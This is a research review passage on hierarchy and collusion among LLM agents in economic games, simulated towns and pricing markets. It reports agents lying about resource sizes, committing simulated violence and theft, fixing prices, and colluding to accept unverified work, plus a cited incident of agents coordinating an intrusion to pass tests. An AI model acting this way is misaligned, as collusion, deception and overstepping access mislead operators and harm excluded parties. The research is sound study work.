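Running the same test with ten agents would show whether sabotage declines as its benefits spread to other rivals. Adding a way to deceive the judge would show whether agents turn to lying when sabotage sets them back too much. Retraining some of the agents on the winners' behaviour would test whether selection can weaken the restraint that Sonnet 5.5 showed. So far, researchers have tested that restraint only in a model whose training did not depend on beating its rivals in the game.

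## Whether differences in power help or harm the group

Most experiments on rivalry give all agents equal powers, but operators often give one agent more power, such as the right to reject another's work or divide a budget. The public goods game shows why this inequality could help or harm the group.

Suppose five agents have 20 tokens each, and contributions to a shared pool are multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. An agent gains 13.6 tokens by keeping all its tokens instead of contributing them. If a leader can fine it 15 tokens for this, keeping them leaves it worse off than contributing. Once the others believe the threat, the leader never has to carry it out, and the group ends with 160 tokens instead of 100.

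But if the leader can also decide how to divide the 160, it can give the other four 20 each, which is what they would have had without any cooperation, and keep 80. The group's total is still as high as it can be, but the leader has taken the entire gain. If it gives the others any less, they would be better off without a leader. Whether the leader helps the group therefore depends on what it can do, and on whether we count the group's total or what is left for everyone else.

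*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) supports the case for leaders. In a common-pool game, candidates drafted policies for managing the resource, and the agents elected one candidate, whose policy guided the next harvest. Elected policies led to the best outcomes for welfare and survival, and the agents most often elected candidates who aimed to maximise the group's reward. However, a leader who sets a policy is helping the group coordinate, so the results are little evidence of what leaders do when they can benefit themselves.

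### Bosses and kings

SovSim, the simulation in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gives a leader the power to take. Four copies of one model share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. An ordinary member can take up to $30 per round, in steps of $3. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, so the group can take $60 every round without shrinking the pool. If less than $12 remains, the pool is gone for good. In each round an agent earns

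(amount taken)/3 + (amount left in the pool)/4

Taking one more dollar therefore gains the taker about 8 cents and costs the other three 75 cents between them.

The game has four versions. In the version with equals, all four agents choose at the same time. In the boss version, three workers choose first, and the boss sees what they took before choosing. The boss and the workers have the same limit of $30. In the king version, the king chooses after the peasants and can take everything that is left. The last version adds an announcement by the king, before the peasants choose, of the size of the pool, which the king may lie about. Every agent knows how many rounds remain. The researchers ran each version five times with each of 11 models. The table gives the number of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

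| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
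| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models (of 55) | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |

GPT-5 kept the pool from collapsing in all five runs among equals and in none of the five under a king. If the king made no difference, a split that extreme would happen about once in 126 tries. GPT-4o kept the pool from collapsing in both conditions. But the runs are less independent than they look, because the researchers set the models to choose their most likely wording each time, and several models gave identical results in every run. When the researchers allowed more randomness, GPT-4o's pool collapsed under a king in one run out of five.

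The boss and the king differ only in the limit on what they can take, so this is the cleanest comparison in the experiment. Across the six models in the main analysis, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds under a boss and 4.5 under a king. But the experiment did not include a group of four equals who could each take as much as they liked. Such a group might have emptied the pool as fast as a group under a king, in which case the cause would be the missing limit, not the inequality.

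The agents' behavior also depends on knowing when the game ends. GPT-4o's king typically took about $15 a round until round 11 and then about $75 in round 12, reasoning that the pool no longer needed to regenerate. Groups of equals did much the same. Llama's earned exactly $920 in total, which is what four agents get if each takes $15 for 11 rounds and $30 in the last. "Survival" here means reaching the final round, whether or not anything is left in the pool afterward. A king that didn't know when the game would end would have more reason to hold back throughout.

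### Why the pools collapsed

The kings that emptied the pool mostly hurt themselves. In one run, GPT-4o-mini's peasants left $78 and the king took $72, which earned it 25.5. It could have taken $18 instead, leaving $60 to double, and earned 21 in every round, or about 257 over the whole game if it took everything at the end. A purely selfish king that planned ahead would have left enough in the pool to refill it, so these collapses are better evidence of short-sightedness than of skilful rent extraction.

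The prompts may have contributed, since they gave the formula for one month's payoff but set no goal for the 12 months as a whole and didn't include the rule that the pool collapses below $12. But when the researchers asked six of the models directly whether to take the maximum at once or harvest sustainably, each chose correctly at least 92% of the time. Several of them still didn't apply that strategy as kings.

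GPT-5 failed for a different reason. Its king took about the same share of what the peasants left (37.5% on average) as its boss took of what the workers left (37.3%). In the first round the king took an average of $25.80, an amount a boss could also have taken. But GPT-5's peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable harvest in 64% of their decisions, compared with 8% for its workers. The peasants reasoned that the king could take whatever they left, so they should secure their own payoff first. Unlimited power can therefore harm a group even when its holder makes little use of it.

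Llama's agents tried to be moderate but didn't adjust as the pool shrank. Three peasants took $15 each and the king took $60, leaving $15, which doubled to $30. In the next round the peasants took $9 each, leaving $3, which was below the threshold.

With Gemini 3.1 Flash, the pool survived because the king held back. The peasants took more than their share in every round, but the king did so in only one round of 12. Agents with equal power who choose at the same time can't make up for one another's excess in this way.

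Letting the king announce the size of the pool affected the division more than the total. Kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, and in five of the six models it was usually too low. They had been told in the prompt that the announcement didn't need to be true. The pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average instead of 4.5, a difference that chance could explain, but the king's share of what was left rose from 56% to 65%. Kings didn't always lie for their own gain, though. One o3 king announced $80 when the pool held $120 and then took nothing.

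### Managers who can punish

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested the power to punish. Their Hierarchical Game is the same five-agent public goods game, plus a manager who sees what each agent contributed. In every round the manager can spend up to 10 tokens on fines and 10 on rewards. Each token it spends takes three tokens from another agent or gives that agent three. At that rate, deterring one agent from keeping all its tokens takes 5 tokens, so the manager can deter at most two such agents per round. The manager can't take anyone's tokens for itself.

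In the headline result, Grok 3 contributed in 16% of its decisions without a manager and in 100% with one. However, only the agents with a manager could send messages. A separate experiment varied only whether agents could send messages.

| Condition | Grok 3 contributes | Qwen Plus contributes |
|---|---|---|
| No messages, no manager (first experiment) | 16% | 0% |
| No messages, no manager (second experiment) | 4.5% | 0% |
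| Messages, no manager | 95% | 62% |
| Messages and a manager | 100% | 56–76% |

Talking explains nearly all of the improvement. Having a manager added five points for Grok, while the effect for Qwen ranged from a small loss to a modest gain, depending on how the group chose its manager. These differences are uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed 96% of the time in the first experiment and 55.5% in the second, under what appear to be the same conditions, and DeepSeek V3 went from 64% to 97%. Seyedin and colleagues ran most conditions five times and don't estimate the variation between runs.

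The percentages also don't show how much each agent gave, because any contribution above zero counted as cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% without messages but gave only 10 of its 20 tokens on average. If all five agents give 10, each finishes with 26 tokens instead of the 32 it would have if they all gave 20. With messages but still no manager, Claude gave an average of 19.9.

Mixed groups are a fairer test of the manager because their members could talk in both conditions. Each group had one agent from each of five of the six model families. All six mixes contributed 99 to 100% of the time with an elected manager. Without one, the rate fell by half a percentage point in the only mix that excluded Qwen, and by 9 to 19.5 points in the five that included it. This is reasonable evidence that a manager helps when a group contains a persistent free rider, although each mix was run only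 twice without a manager.

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that peer pressure can contain one free rider but not two. Four Claude agents kept one Qwen agent contributing almost all the time. But the mix that included Qwen and left out Grok, the other frequent free rider, still fell to 85.5%. Which peers are in the group may matter as much as the number of free riders.

A bad manager can also be worse than none. Four Claude workers contributed an average of 10 tokens each under a Qwen manager and 19.9 under a Grok manager. Claude agents who could exchange messages but had no manager also contributed 19.9. The main measure, the cooperation score, was 100% in all three cases, so it does not reflect the lower contributions under Qwen.

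Grok was an effective manager despite its poor record as a contributor. Groups it managed ranked second or third in tokens earned, while those managed by GPT-4o, a reliable contributor, ranked at or near fifth. But the workers were copies of the manager, so these results are hard to attribute to the manager alone. Rewards also create tokens, so a manager can raise its group's earnings by spending its budget on them, even if nobody contributes more.

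### Pay, secrecy and elections

The agents elected a manager every five rounds, and candidates could send private messages to voters. When the job paid nothing, only Claude and Qwen offered deals. Three more models did so when the job came with a salary of 5 tokens a round.

| Model | Deal offers per 100 agent-rounds, no salary | With salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
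| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

This fits the economic prediction that candidates will put effort into winning a paid office. But the counts probably overstate vote-trading. Seyedin and colleagues define a deal offer as an exchange of votes for rewards, yet in one of their examples Qwen proposes that two agents each contribute 10 tokens, which is ordinary cooperation. The two sides kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end. Messages were free, so campaigning didn't directly use any of the group's tokens.

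Secrecy had a smaller effect. When everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never gave much less than they had promised. When a punished agent saw only that it had lost tokens, the three models broke their promises in 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of messages. Qwen broke its promises in about 21% of messages either way, and DeepSeek never did. Secrecy could plausibly lead to more broken promises, but differences of two to four points mean little when two measurements of the same condition can differ by 40 points. Punished agents could also infer who had punished them, since only the manager could punish anyone.

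Elections rarely removed a manager. Groups made up of a single model held 27 elections and re-elected the manager every time. Mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48 elections, with the job passing between Grok and Claude. Random voting would have replaced managers far more often, so incumbents did have an advantage. Seyedin and colleagues attribute this to challengers splitting the opposition vote.

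They also conclude that leadership changes only in groups that mix models, but the data are too weak to establish this. If the four changes had fallen at random among the 75 elections, all four would have landed in mixed groups about 16% of the time. Re-election also isn't necessarily a failure, because a group that already contributes nearly everything has little reason to change its manager. A proper test of elections would need a manager who was visibly doing harm.

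### Equals in large groups

The groups of equals in SovSim kept the pool from collapsing in 52 of 55 runs, so a leader could hardly have improved their survival. Larger groups of equals can do much worse. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for three games and turn them into code. The games were a public goods game, a common-pool game and one in which at least half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster. They asked for a selfish strategy in half of the prompts and a collective one in the other half. The groups had no leader, and players could not communicate or see who had done what.

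Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude. After each set of games, users compared their earnings with another user's and tended to copy whoever had earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 such generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare ranges from 0% for the worst possible outcome to 100% for the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
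|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Small groups protect cooperation partly by chance. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of collective users, and their success encourages others to copy them. With groups of 64, this almost never happens. Larger groups also made free riding more attractive in the public goods game, because the multiplier was always 2. A contributor got back half of what it gave in a group of four but only a 32nd in a group of 64. Part of the collapse of cooperation in large groups therefore comes from the payoffs rather than the number of agents itself.

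Equal power doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but these groups also lacked every other means of coordinating. Willis and colleagues suggest reputation, communication and limits on what agents can do as possible remedies. Messages alone greatly increased Grok's contributions in the Hierarchical Game, so a large group may need communication more than it needs a leader.

### Five towns without an appointed leader

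The agents in Akkil and colleagues' Emergence World had no appointed leader but could gain power in several ways. Ten agents lived in a simulated town, each with a different job. They needed credits to buy energy and died if their energy ran out. They earned credits mainly by persuading the others to vote for their achievements. Any agent could propose a law, a new resident or another agent's removal, and a proposal passed with 70% of the vote. Agents could also punch and rob one another or burn buildings, although the rules prohibited all three. Five towns with identical roles and starting conditions ran for 15 days.

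| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No violence, theft or arson; 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Violence and arson throughout, alongside moderate voting |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Retaliatory violence from the first day; all dead within a week |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little crime, but nobody voted on any proposal |
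| All four | 3 | The most voting, with frequent deadlock |

A lack of domination was evidently not enough to keep a town going. GPT-5-mini's agents all died even though they committed few crimes. All of Gemini's agents survived, despite committing crimes throughout.

Wealth was most concentrated in the mixed town, which had a Gini coefficient of 0.59, compared with 0.48 in Claude's town and 0.51 in Gemini's. The difference is larger than it looks, because Akkil and colleagues counted only survivors. The mixed town had three, and the coefficient for three agents can't exceed 0.67, so one survivor must have held roughly nine-tenths of the credits. We can't tell from the coefficient alone whether that agent contributed to the deaths of the other seven or only outlived them.

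Agents also extracted resources without holding any rank. Claude's town had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases of agents asking for credits by falsely claiming to have none, though many were the same claim repeated to several agents. As in the Hierarchical Game, agents proposed political deals but seldom completed them. Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed trades across all five towns.

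Behaviour changed when the models shared a town. Grok's violations fell from 4.6% of its actions in its own town to 0.4% in the mixed one, and Gemini's fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. GPT-5-mini's barely changed. Claude's rose from zero to 0.04%, and one agent committed all three violations. A Gemini agent had burned down the Claude agent's home and the library twice each, and the Claude agent then threatened it and robbed it twice. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it.

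That is plausible, but the comparison also changed the agents' jobs. In its own town Grok filled all ten roles, including a mediator instructed to provoke conflict. In the mixed town it filled only three roles, and the mediator wasn't one of them. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had violation rates of 0.6%, 3.1% and 7.8%, which differ far more than Gemini's averages in the two towns. The role description of the agent with the highest rate encouraged it to "destabilize rivals". Every agent's prompt also suggested the idea of dominating others, listing punching and intimidation among the ways to assert social dominance and restore its influence, though it warned that violence was criminal.

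Akkil and colleagues report one representative run per town. Ten deaths in one town are not ten independent results, because one agent's violence provokes another's. The comparison between Grok and Claude is therefore one town against one town, and a single run could show a collapse even if Grok's towns collapsed only half the time. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and describe the broad outcomes as consistent, which is reassuring, but they don't give the number of runs or the results of each. They also make no statistical claims about which model is best.

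### Which powers decide the outcome

A limit on what the leader can take has the clearest effect of any feature in these experiments. It works partly by changing what the other agents expect, as the behavior of GPT-5 agents in the peasant role shows. So even an operator who trusts the lead agent has a reason to cap its share of a budget and tell the other agents about the cap.

The effect of a leader also depends on how well the group would do without one. Groups of equals in SovSim rarely failed, so a leader could do much more harm than good. The mixed groups in the Hierarchical Game included a free rider, and a manager helped them. Which model holds the power also matters. Zhang and Krishnamurthy found that groups answered more accurately when their central agents were the reliable ones. Elections have not yet been shown to choose good leaders or correct bad choices.

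Few experiments change only the leader's authority. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) calls the direct evidence on agent teams contradictory and notes that earlier comparisons changed prompts, roles and tools along with the hierarchy. In its own experiment, teams work on each of 43 products under two conditions, with the same models in the same roles. In one condition the manager can send work back for revision up to twice, and in the other it can only comment. But the manager reviews reports and has no common pool to take from, so the experiment can't compare the benefits of better coordination with the harm from a leader taking shared resources.

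These studies don't compare leaders who can punish, leaders who can take and leaders who can do both in the same game. SovSim's kings could take but not punish, while the Hierarchical Game's managers could punish but not take. Researchers could easily test both powers in SovSim. An agent that takes $30 instead of $15 gains only 1.25 in that round, so even a small fine would deter it. Researchers could give the last mover the right to fine, the right to exceed $30, both or neither, and let the agents talk in all four versions. They would also need a group of equals with no limit on what they can take, groups that fail without a leader, and an end date that the agents don't know.

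The results should then report the leader's payoff separately from everyone else's. Suppose a leader with both powers kept the pool from running out and doubled the group's total payoff, but the other three agents got no more than they would have without a leader. By the usual measures of survival and welfare, hierarchy would have succeeded, even though the leader kept the entire gain.

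## Coalitions and collusion against the rest of the group

Agents without special powers can still gain an advantage over others by forming a coalition, a subset of agents that coordinate for their joint benefit. Many coalitions just get work done, but some benefit their members at the expense of the agents left out or of the people the agents serve. Either kind will last only if its members would rather stay than leave.

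### When a coalition is stable

Suppose agents A, B and C can work alone, in a pair or all together, and each group shares its earnings equally. A and B work especially well together.

| Grouping | A earns | B earns | C earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| A with B, C alone | 10 | 10 | 6 | 26 |
| A with C, B alone | 8 | 6 | 8 | 22 |
| B with C, A alone | 6 | 8 | 8 | 22 |
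| All together | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

A coalition can be stable even when it lowers the group's total payoff. If agents A and B each earn 10 as a pair, neither gains by leaving, because each would earn 6 alone or 8 with C. All three would earn more in total by working together, but A and B would each have to give up 1 for C to gain 3.

Game theorists have several definitions of stability, which differ in what other agents are allowed to do. A grouping is Nash-stable if no agent would rather work alone or join another group, even one that doesn't want it. The pairing of A and B is not Nash-stable, because C would like to join. It is individually stable, because under that definition A and B can turn away a newcomer who would leave them worse off. It is also core-stable, meaning that no set of agents could form a new group in which all of them did better. If all three together earned only 15,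 C would get 5 by joining and would prefer to stay out, so the pairing would be Nash-stable too.

Some games have no Nash-stable grouping. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives the example of a strong agent that earns 0.85 alone and a weak one that earns 0.25. Together they would earn about 0.32 each, so the weak agent always gains by joining the strong one, which always gains by leaving.

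Guo and colleagues also tested how often LLM agents reach a Nash-stable grouping, in which no agent wants to move to another team. Six agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, formed teams to answer questions. In every round, each agent compared its team with the alternatives, and one agent could move. When the prompt only asked for a preference, 41.8% of episodes ended in a stable grouping, compared with 28.3% for random teams. Asking the agents to reason step by step raised the rate to 58.4%, and a prompt that made them consider skills, coordination costs and their own share raised it to 73.2%. With this last prompt, the rate fell from 82.3% for four agents to 57.2% for ten.

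These figures probably measure consistency more than good judgement. Guo and colleagues judged stability by the preferences that agents stated, and the best prompt also made agents much more likely to repeat the same answer (86% of the time instead of 64%). By the paper's own formula, each of the six agents would have earned more than 0.5 alone and less than 0.2 in any pair, so an agent trying to maximise its earnings would have left its team. Yet the average team had about two members. These models, all from 2024, could settle into teams, but we don't know whether the teams would have lasted if leaving had brought a real reward.

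### Telling collusion from teamwork

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion as cooperation between agents in an undesired manner, but does not specify who must object to it. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a subset of agents advances its own interests at other participants' expense. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, define collusion in teams with a shared goal as coordination by a subset of agents that steers the outcome away from that goal.

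Applying any of these definitions means estimating what would have happened without the coalition. Two coding agents that privately agree who will fix which bug have formed a coalition, but they haven't cheated anyone if the team finishes sooner. If they agree to leave all the hard bugs to a third agent, they are colluding. In Seyedin and colleagues' game, candidates for paid office offered vote deals, which count as collusion only if somebody else lost because of them. The losers may be outside the group, as when all the agents selling in a market keep prices high and only the buyers lose.

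### Taking sides without a plan

Agents can also favour their own group without agreeing to. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* describes tests of 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, in which eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It then made single decisions that differed in one respect at a time. Favouritism was measured as the points an agent gave to the member of its own group minus the points it gave to the member of the other.

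Favouritism depended heavily on whether agents gave up points of their own by giving. When they gave up nothing, a group label without any shared history produced favouritism of 6.2 points in GPT-4.1-mini and 9.6 in GPT-5.6-terra. When agents could keep points for themselves, these figures fell to 1.8 and 2.3, and ten rounds of shared history then added 3.8 and 7.8 points. Earlier experiments that tested only giving without loss therefore exaggerated the effect of the label and largely missed the effect of shared history.

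The experimenter replaced the real history with scripted ones to find out what the agents had learned from experience. In the table's last column, the groups favoured their own members, but the particular insider had been stingy to the agent and the particular outsider had been generous.

| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
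|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Every model turned against its own group after seeing the group favour the other side, which loyalty does not easily explain. An individual's reputation outweighed the group's behaviour in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, while the four smallest sided with the group.

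GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5.5 split their points evenly in ordinary play, so they never saw a bias to copy. But when scripted agents showed a bias, both models followed it. A model that is fair among copies of itself may therefore take sides when it joins agents that already do. Opus 5.5 seems more resistant, since it copied generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied favouritism.

The group's public stance after a betrayal also affected how much an agent favoured its group. Two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the others went along. Fifteen rounds later, GPT-5.6-terra's favouritism towards its group was 2.3 points if nobody had done anything about it, 6.1 if the offenders had apologised, 6.9 if they had returned the points and 9.3 if the rest of the group had reprimanded them.

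Agents also tended to stay in their groups. Those running on eight of the 15 OpenAI models never accepted a free offer to change groups, and those on six more accepted at most 10% of the time. But each agent kept its own wealth either way, so the offers don't show whether agents would leave for a profit. The smaller models' results also depend on the prompt's wording. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the effect of history in GPT-4.1-mini, but the effect persisted in the nine stronger models under all four wordings.

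### Price-fixing

Much of the early work on collusion among LLM agents concerned prices. In 2024, Fish and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agents running competing firms kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that the prompt change that had raised prices in the original experiment raised them again, though not as close to the monopoly level. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), untuned agents priced erratically and coordinated only on average, but became more stable after the researchers optimised their prompts for profit. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could keep prices high when they set a price every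 period and saw a full record of their rival's prices. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

High prices can also be fragile. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, started with two copies of a DeepSeek model prompted to value future profits. The two models settled on prices 22% above the competitive level.

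| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | 10% |
| One able to see its rival's past prices, one not | 7% |
| One LLM and one simple reinforcement learner | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

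The collapse with five sellers is good evidence that LLM agents don't fix prices in every market, but the rise with three shows that adding a competitor doesn't always help. Mixing model sizes didn't help either. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed, so an informal hierarchy may make collusion easier. Two sellers whose only goal was immediate profit priced competitively, so the high prices depended on a goal the experimenters had written.

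### How collusion builds up over time

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied a case where the reason to collude is less obvious than it is for sellers, using a game that Shi and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. Two agents work together for ten episodes. In each one, both complete a task and then check each other's work. An agent may accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of how the partner did it. But the logs run to thousands of characters, and each agent can send only about 1,000, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject everything. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept anyway.

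The feedback rewards agents for breaking the rule by accepting work without evidence. An agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches whether the work was correct. If the partner is right with probability p, accepting without evidence earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). In Luo and colleagues' runs, p was 0.87, so accepting earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3. The incentive to break the rule grows as agents become more capable, because a competent partner's work is more often correct and an honest rejection is therefore more often scored as wrong.

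Shi and colleagues found that no pair colluded in the first episode, but by the end pairs had colluded in 93.6% of runs across ten models. The agents mostly persuaded themselves to collude. Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a private note relaxing the rule before they first broke it.

Luo and colleagues then retrained Qwen3.6-27B to base its verdicts on evidence. During training, a correct verdict with the full log scored +1, a rejection without the log scored 0, and an acceptance without the log scored −1 even if the work was right. On new tasks, collusive episodes fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, although the game's feedback still penalised honest rejections. When given a full log, the trained model accepted work as often as before, so it hadn't simply learned to reject.

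This is a milder offence than price-fixing, because most of the accepted work was correct and the agents couldn't have completed the check that the rule required. It harms the operator, who believes that each agent has checked the other's work and receives errors that a real check might have caught.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

An operator who discovers such an arrangement could stop the reward or replace one of the agents. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested both responses in a version of the same game with code-checking tasks and a tighter message limit. Each pair was two copies of one model. Once both agents had accepted each other's unverified work in two episodes, Cahyono saved their history and resumed it several times, changing one condition each time. Cahyono used 15 saved histories for each of three models. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in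 which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
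| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents clearly kept colluding after the reward ended. Even a penalty that cancelled everything an agent could earn by accepting had little effect without an explanation. It made no difference whether a pair had started with an explicit agreement or had drifted into accepting. GPT-6-Luna was the most responsive model, but its drop after the notice appeared in only 8 of 15 histories.

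The zeros for replacing one agent are misleading, because an episode counts as collusive only if both agents accept. With the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted, but the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. With the reward still running, the newcomer soon learned to accept too. Within five episodes, GPT-6-Luna pairs with one newcomer had colluded two more times in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. New DeepSeek pairs always colluded that quickly, so an experienced partner couldn't speed them up. When the newcomer ran on a different model, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs.

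Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in every history. Deleting only the chat, the private notes or the reasons given for verdicts usually did not end it. Of the nine combinations of model and deleted part, only deleting GPT-6-Luna's chat stopped collusion completely.

The collusion also ended when the agents could follow the rule honestly. Cahyono announced that complete logs would now fit, and planted faults in one agent's work. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, and agents with wiped memories never did. So the colluding agents still used evidence when they had it, though this test doesn't show whether they would have demanded a log if one had not arrived.

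The agents had probably learned to treat a summary as good enough, rather than to be loyal to a partner. In further tests with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked colluding agents whether they had received the full log. None of their 60 answers was a lie, even though the partner lost 10 points when they told the truth. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favour, the agent accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases. This looks more like a shared bad habit than a conspiracy, but the habit may be harder for the operator to remove because it doesn't depend on the partner who helped to form it.

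Cahyono's rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, because the experiment used only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. In a small test with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that remembered only their last five episodes stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. In another five histories, which used database searches instead of code, announcing the end of the reward nearly stopped collusion, which occurred in only 1 of 25 episodes.

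### How much collusion is unprompted

In Shi and colleagues' game, the experimenters rewarded agents for colluding and set a rule that left no honest way to earn the reward, though nobody told the agents to collude. Without the reward, Cahyono's pairs didn't collude in any of 450 episodes. The reward was therefore necessary to start collusion in this game, but not to keep it going.

Nakamura and colleagues looked for collusion without such a reward. They gave 19 models cooperative tasks, such as allocating software jobs, and opened a private channel between two members of each team. With ordinary instructions, the pairs from 11 models did better relative to their teammates when they had the channel than when they didn't. When the prompt told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the number rose to 15.

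Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models have a propensity to collude, but 11 out of 19 is weak evidence. If the channel had no effect and each difference was equally likely to be positive or negative, at least 11 would be positive about a third of the time. At least 15 would be positive only about 1% of the time, so the effect of the instruction to favour the pair is much more convincing. In a model's ratings of the conversations, collusive talk clearly rose in two of the 19 models with ordinary instructions and in 15 with the instruction to favour the pair. In one message from an ordinary run, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests avoiding duplicates, which is just teamwork. Some agents planned to collude but didn't act on the plan.

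In controlled experiments, agents often collude without being told to, but there is little evidence that they do so without an incentive. Cases outside these experiments suggest that ordinary goals can provide that incentive. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a report by Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals on its own initiative in a simulated vending business. Luo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI security test coordinated an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems without human direction, apparently to pass tests that they couldn't solve.

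None of this shows whether agents would choose to collude if they knew it was unfair and had an honest alternative. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* sets out a useful design for testing whether they would collude knowing it was unfair. It offers agents a tool for colluding, tells them that using it is unfair to the others, and compares their response with how they respond to a fair tool. Agents that accepted both tools equally often might simply be using whatever the prompt offered. If they accepted only the fair tool, the collusion in Shi and colleagues' game would look more like a result of the game's impossible rule than of a general willingness to cheat.

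## How status competition can be detected

An experimenter can rerun a game without the prize or with different titles, but the operator of a working system mostly has to rely on messages, logs and results. Rank, deference, extraction, deception, sabotage and collusion leave different traces in those records, so the operator needs different measures to detect them.

### Hierarchy

Concentration of work or attention suggests a hierarchy only if it exceeds what chance would produce. An operator can count each agent's contributions, calculate the share made by the most active tenth of agents, then randomly reassign the same number of contributions among the agents a thousand times. If the real share is higher than nearly all the simulated ones, chance is unlikely to explain the concentration.

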